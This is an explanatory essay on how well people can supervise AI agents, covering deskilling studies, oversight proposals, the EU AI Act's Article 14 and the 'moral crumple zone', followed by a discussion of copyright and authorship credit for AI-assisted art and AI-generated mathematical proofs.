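A trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin is closer to the work of supervising coding agents. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, and those who had AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. They were not significantly faster at the task either. Scores were lowest among developers who had left the coding or debugging to AI.

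Another trial had the opposite result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. In all these studies people chose how to use the AI, so the differences in results could partly reflect differences between the people themselves. Still, the similar pattern across the studies suggests that handing over the whole task is worse for learning than asking for explanations.

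*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes between learning less than you might have and losing a skill you already had. It also cites an experiment on decision-making that found no loss of skill after AI assistance.

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before and some after their clinics began using it for other procedures. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the researchers didn't assign the AI at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes several published objections, including that the patients in the two periods differed and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

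There is reasonable evidence that people learn less when they hand over whole tasks. The evidence that experienced workers lose skills is weaker, and none of these studies measured how well people supervise agents. The risk is probably greatest for people who start supervising a kind of work before they have learned to do it.

### The case that agents push people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The three researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that regulators and companies rely on people to catch agents' mistakes, but that agents produce more than people can follow, and continued use of AI weakens the attention and judgment people need to supervise agents. They say that the more autonomy an agent has, the less able its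 supervisor becomes to intervene.

They want developers and employers to treat the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Their proposals fall into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The supervisor records her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. |
| Decision design | The agent presents related changes together and asks for approval only where someone needs to use judgment. |
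| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants known errors to see whether she catches them. |
| Training and exercises | She regularly does the underlying task without AI. |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes breaks, works in shifts or rotates between tasks. |
| Role design | The person who checks the work gains nothing from approving it, and has no targets for volume. |

The paper draws on earlier research for most of these ideas, but it doesn't test them together on people who supervise agents. The researchers acknowledge that some of the ideas have drawbacks, since monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance and users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

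The coding experiment gives some support for planting errors. After a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect was in the next task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that is typical, an employer would have to plant errors often to keep people alert. But only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect could last much longer than it suggests. Bainbridge also warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures would make operators stop trusting it. An employer can reduce that risk by telling supervisors about the planted errors and removing any they miss.

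Friction can also become routine. Bainbridge described plants that required operators to keep a written log so that they would pay attention, and observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If people must answer "what evidence would change your mind?" before every approval, they could soon give the same answer each time. The question is more likely to work if it appears only before important decisions.

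Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, they argue, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise and keep track of. The coding experiment suggests that people can improve, but practice with agents may not be enough. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first solutions performed. Participants ran extra checks about as often as before, but chose better ones. They may have improved partly because they knew that the study contained traps. People at work seldom get such feedback before something they missed causes a problem.

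### Ways to ask less of the supervisor

Many developers of agents accept that nobody can watch every step, and want people to check more selectively. One method is supervision by exception, in which a system handles routine cases and passes doubtful ones to a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from *READY or Not*, the proposal for evaluating company agents. Two systems had almost the same accuracy alone, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. Choosing a system that needs less review can therefore save companies a good deal of human time, although both of these still needed a lot. The method also depends on the system identifying its doubtful cases correctly and on the person judging them correctly.

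Agents can also ask users questions when they are unsure. Users of Magentic-UI liked its questions, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that a question about every decision would overwhelm people. An agent may also make an important assumption without treating it as uncertain. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to a children's museum lived in Washington State and that visitors to the Seattle Aquarium did not, apparently because the aquarium's website required visitors to tick an extra box to get the local price. The user could easily have settled this if the agent had asked. There is little evidence yet on how often agents ask about the assumptions that matter most.

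There is better evidence for automated first review. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review 89 pieces of code they had written, all with formally proved security flaws. The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. This is higher than the human detection rates above, but the tasks were different. Every piece of code was also flawed, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Before relying on an automated reviewer, a company would need to know how often it raises false alarms.

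A person may still catch things that automated reviewers miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person working with several agents on three experiments. The person caught only 12% to 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, while the agents often diagnosed problems themselves from code and logs. The person contributed by checking that the results made physical and scientific sense. This is a good reason to give people and automated reviewers different things to look for. If both look for the same errors, the person may be less careful because she assumes the software has already checked.

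People can also check an agent's results instead of its steps. This worked well for the rewrite of Bun, which already had extensive tests. It is riskier when the checks are incomplete, or when the agent writes them during the same task. The experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed sometimes took passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. The hidden defects in the coding experiment were designed to expose this mistake. Checking only results also misses harm that an agent does along the way, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

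All four methods reduce how much people have to check. Automated review and independent tests also rely less on people staying vigilant, so they are more promising than the other two where good tests exist. But someone still has to decide what the tests should cover, and people in the experiments were weakest at working out what might go wrong.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The requirement would probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not to a developer's ordinary coding agent.

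The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
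- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the law requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

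These rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and policing. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI used in products that already have their own EU safety rules, or as a safety component of those products.

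Article 14 covers three of the four conditions for effective supervision fairly well. It requires that people can monitor the system, interpret its output and stop it, but it doesn't explicitly require that they have enough time. Its provision on automation bias is also weak, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Participants in the coding experiment knew the checks were incomplete, and most still missed the hidden defects.

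### When oversight protects the system

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He compared 41 such policies with research on how people use these systems and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies then give false reassurance, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

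Green proposed that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. He was writing about government decisions, but the argument also applies to any employer that gives an AI agent more freedom because a person will check its work. If that person catches half of the errors, the employer should decide whether the agent is safe enough with the other half getting through.

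This is a stronger argument against relying on a supervisor than against having one. Someone who can stop an agent may prevent some harm even if she misses much of it. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so regulators could ask providers for evidence that people do. The effect of this requirement will depend largely on whether regulators ask for test results or accept a stop button and a training course as sufficient evidence.

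When oversight fails, the human supervisor may take the blame, which can protect the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because the autopilot normally flew the plane then. An employee who approves hundreds of agent actions a day could be in a similar position. If one of those actions causes harm, the log will record that she approved it, but perhaps not that she had only four seconds to read the request.

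## How do law and science credit work that AI mostly did?

An employee who approves an agent's action may be blamed if it goes wrong, but she won't necessarily get credit if it goes well. That depends on who awards the credit. Under copyright law, it depends on how far a person controlled the wording or the image. Journals consider who will answer for a paper, and a recent proposal for mathematics would consider where the ideas came from.

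### Copyright needs a human author

Copyright protects the way someone expresses something, such as the words of a report or the composition of a picture, but not the ideas, facts or methods in it. In the United States, the author has to be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by trying to register an image, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with his AI system as its author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court pointed to rules that make little sense for a machine: copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, heirs can inherit it, and transferring it requires a signature. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

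The decision doesn't settle the more common situation, in which someone uses AI and claims to be the author herself. Thaler argued that he was the author because he had built and used the system, but he raised this too late for the court to consider.

The Copyright Office addressed that situation in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that, with the systems then available, prompts alone don't make someone an author, because the user describes what to produce but doesn't control how the system produces it. One of its examples was a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The resulting image showed all of this, but the prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the human hand that held the newspaper. In the Office's view, rewriting the prompt many times doesn't make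 the user an author either, because the user is still waiting to see what the system produces.

A person can still own the copyright in parts of a work that AI mostly made. If she uploads her own drawing and it remains recognisable in the result, she keeps her rights in what she drew. She can also claim copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, and in her own edits if they are original enough. Sumner typed almost none of the new version of Bun, but he kept it close to a program he had first written by hand. Any of his own expression that survived the translation would probably still be protected. Someone who prompted an AI to write a similar program from scratch would have a much weaker claim.

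Critics of the Office's position compare prompting to Jackson Pollock's painting, since he couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his body, and that control matters, not whether the artist can foresee the result. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how closely a system follows instructions. The Office said it might reach a different conclusion if prompts came to give people enough control.

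### Why 624 prompts failed and 35 edits succeeded

Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He said he entered at least 624 prompts and revisions to get the image he wanted. He then edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it with another AI program. The Copyright Office was willing to consider his own edits if he gave up any claim to what Midjourney had generated. He declined, and in September 2023 its Review Board upheld the Office's refusal to register the picture.

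Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, had more success with *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. He started from a generated image and made about 35 changes by inpainting, which means selecting an area of a picture and having the AI redo it. The Office first refused this work too, but reversed that decision in January 2025 after Keirsey explained his process and supplied a video of it. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material. Someone who copied the whole composition might infringe his copyright, but the generated pieces remain unprotected.

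Keirsey decided which part of the image to change and where each new element went, and he could show this. Allen may well have spent far more time on his picture, but US copyright law doesn't protect effort on its own, so the number of prompts or hours is poor evidence of authorship.

#### A different answer in Beijing

Allen might have won in China, where the Beijing Internet Court ruled in November 2023 that a man named Li was the author of a portrait he had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. A blogger had used the portrait, which showed a young woman, to illustrate a poem without asking Li. The court agreed that an AI model can't be an author, but it saw Li's own aesthetic judgment in how he chose and ordered the prompts, set the parameters, and made adjustments after seeing the results. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay Li 500 yuan, about $70.

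But courts in China don't protect every generated image. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer hadn't shown enough original input. Chinese courts and the US Copyright Office therefore disagree mainly about whether choosing and refining prompts can ever be enough for copyright.

### Journals ask who will answer for the paper

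The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says journals shouldn't list chatbots as authors because a chatbot can't take responsibility for whether a paper is accurate, honest and original. *Nature* and *Science* also don't accept AI as an author.

The ICMJE's rules require an author to make a substantial contribution to the design of the research or to its data, help write the paper or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Authors must also disclose their use of AI in the cover letter and in the paper. In the paper, AI help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, and use of AI for analysis or figures goes in the methods section.

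These rules don't limit AI's share of the output. A researcher who designed a trial could have AI draft every sentence and still qualify as an author, provided she revised the draft critically and took responsibility for it. But taking responsibility isn't enough by itself. If an agent designed the study, analysed public data and wrote the paper, someone who only read it and agreed to take responsibility for it would struggle to meet the first condition. The AI couldn't be an author either, so the paper might have no eligible author.

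Mathematicians traditionally expect authors to do more than accept accountability for a paper. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies that drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes a norm that authors should understand their paper's argument and have verified it themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts credited to "OpenAI", with no human authors. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, about half were unverified at the time. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. A company can correct a paper and answer for it legally, but readers can't learn from its name who understands the proof.

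Disclosure would at least help readers judge such work. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require it in detail. His own essay begins with a disclosure that is much more informative than a statement that he "used AI". He used AI to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, and he wrote all the text himself.

### Grading mathematical results

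In early 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a more formal system that gives each result two grades, one for autonomy and one for significance (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*). They worried that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their AI did, and noted that mathematicians have the same incentive because a result attracts more attention if AI was involved.

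| Autonomy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | People produced the core mathematics, and AI's part was minor. |
| C | People and AI both contributed something essential. |
| A | AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention. |

The significance scale runs from 0, for something suitable as a student exercise, to 4, for a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Level 2 covers most publishable papers, and Level 3 covers work fit for the five leading general journals. Only experts in the field can grade significance, because a program that confirms a proof can't assess its importance.

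The grades come with a "human-AI interaction card", which lists in order what each side did and links to the prompts and answers. In the card for a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry, a person asks for the constants in three cases and DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, solves each one. The researchers grade this paper A2. They grade another paper C2, for which Aletheia outlined a proof and two mathematicians worked out the details, with some simpler proofs of their own. Collaboration here requires an essential contribution from each side, but it doesn't require the two to adjust to each other, as philosophers' accounts of joint activity do.

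It can be hard to choose between grades H and C. One paper, about the running time of an algorithm, has grade H because AI contributed only a small part and the human authors "could have supplied those parts themselves". But on one crucial step, Aletheia found a better bound than any of the people who had tried. The mathematicians could have supplied a weaker bound that was enough for their purpose, but that doesn't obviously make the AI's contribution minor.

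### Two results from late 2026

DeepMind and Anthropic have described two recent results in very different terms. DeepMind's result is one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where a number can factor into primes in more than one way. The class group of such a system measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of this group, and in December 2026 DeepMind proved their prediction that one of them, the 5-torsion, has an average size of exactly 2. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the company says its system Cogentic made the discovery under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

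The paper describes how the work went, and an account of it appears in 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. In the style of an interaction card, it would look like this:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Improve a bound that had stood since 2000, then show that the average is finite | Cogentic |
| Push for the exact value | The research team |
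| Show that the average is above 1, then that it is exactly 2 | Cogentic |
| Study the proof, find its core idea and extend the method to every odd prime | Pagano |
| Use the extended method to reprove a 1971 theorem and obtain further results | Cogentic and a second agent, Aletheia 2 |

The proof of the main theorem seems to be grade A, since asking for an exact value is close to posing a question. The later results seem closer to C because they depended on Pagano's general method, but that grade is uncertain because Aletheia 2 also helped people digest Cogentic's proof and develop the general framework. A single grade for the whole project would hide the fact that the mathematician made his main contribution after the AI had finished the proof.

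Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) concerns the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Computer scientists widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, but the paper gives a method whose running time grows more slowly. According to the accompanying statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with "no human input", and researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

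This is also grade A. Under DeepMind's definitions, the main theorem in each case has the same autonomy grade, even though "guided by a mathematician" and "no human input" sound very different. Both results are probably at least Level 3 in significance, though that is for specialists to decide.

A more important difference between the two papers is how well people understood the proofs afterwards. For the Cohen–Lenstra paper, Pagano understood Cogentic's proof well enough to generalise it. The 3-SAT paper's page on Hexagon, a site for mathematical papers, is labelled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". By the traditional norm that authors understand what they publish, the case for naming a human author is much stronger for the Cohen–Lenstra paper, even though AI found both proofs.

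新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) reported that Claude was the only author of the 3-SAT paper, but Hexagon lists Anthropic. Neither credit would satisfy the ICMJE, which accepts a group name only if it comes with the names of people who take responsibility.

### What choosing the problem and checking the proof count for

Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, asks who has contributed what when a person chooses a problem, writes the prompts and selects the final argument from the AI's output. Under DeepMind's grades, the person's choice of problem does not count, because a result stays at A when people only pose the question.

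That is reasonable for 3-SAT, which every computer scientist knows. It is less fair for the eigenweights paper, because the question came out of the mathematicians' own research and few other people could have asked it. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give credit for choosing the problem, as well as for decisive reformulations, new concepts and taking responsibility. He would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. This is close to measuring a marginal contribution, but a mathematician's credit for the same work would shrink as AI improves, so an evaluator would have to specify which year's tools are the baseline.

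The autonomy grade also gives no credit for checking, although checking can be most of the human work. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open, and people then assessed the answers. Of the 200 answers they could clearly mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 50 were valid but answered an easier question than the one Erdős meant, which left 13. Without the assessors, a reader choosing among those 200 would have had about a one in fifteen chance of picking a useful answer. The new solutions among the 13 are still grade A, which correctly describes where the proofs came from but omits the human checking that identified which ones to publish.

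Software now does much of this checking. DeepMind and Anthropic both report that they checked their main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. But DeepMind had not published its Lean code as of 3 December 2026, according to Radar Digital, so outside researchers couldn't repeat that check. Someone also has to check that the formal proof matches the one people read. For 3-SAT, AI models did this too, according to the paper as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Lean can't check whether a paper credits earlier work properly. Feng, Trinh and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce an idea from its training data without attribution, which they give as one reason a human author has to be accountable.

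### One work, different verdicts

Three examples show how the tests can give different results. The first two are the eigenweights and 3-SAT papers. In the third, a hypothetical case, a mathematician finds a new proof, gives an AI half a page of notes describing the steps, and has it write a 20-page paper. She revises the paper critically but changes little of the wording.

| Work | Does a person own the US copyright in the text? | Can a person be the author in a journal? | Who supplied the mathematical ideas? |
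|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | Yes, since a person wrote the final version | Yes, by DeepMind's principle of human authorship | AI |
| 3-SAT | Only in what people wrote, edited or arranged | Only if named people contributed enough and take responsibility | AI |
| The invented proof | Mostly not | Yes, with disclosure | The mathematician |

A person can own the text of the eigenweights paper even though AI did all the mathematics, while the mathematician in the invented example did all the mathematics and may own little more than her notes and edits. Neither of them owns the theorem, because copyright doesn't cover ideas. Anthropic released the 3-SAT paper under a Creative Commons licence that requires anyone who reuses it to give credit. But a copyright licence can only bind people where there is copyright, so in the United States much of the text may be free to copy without naming anyone.

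People who want credit for work they do with AI benefit from keeping a record of how they made it. Keirsey's video helped him register his picture, and an interaction card with the original prompts would show a journal or another mathematician what the person and the AI each contributed. The finished work alone usually can't show this, because a 20-page proof looks the same whether the idea came from the person or the machine.
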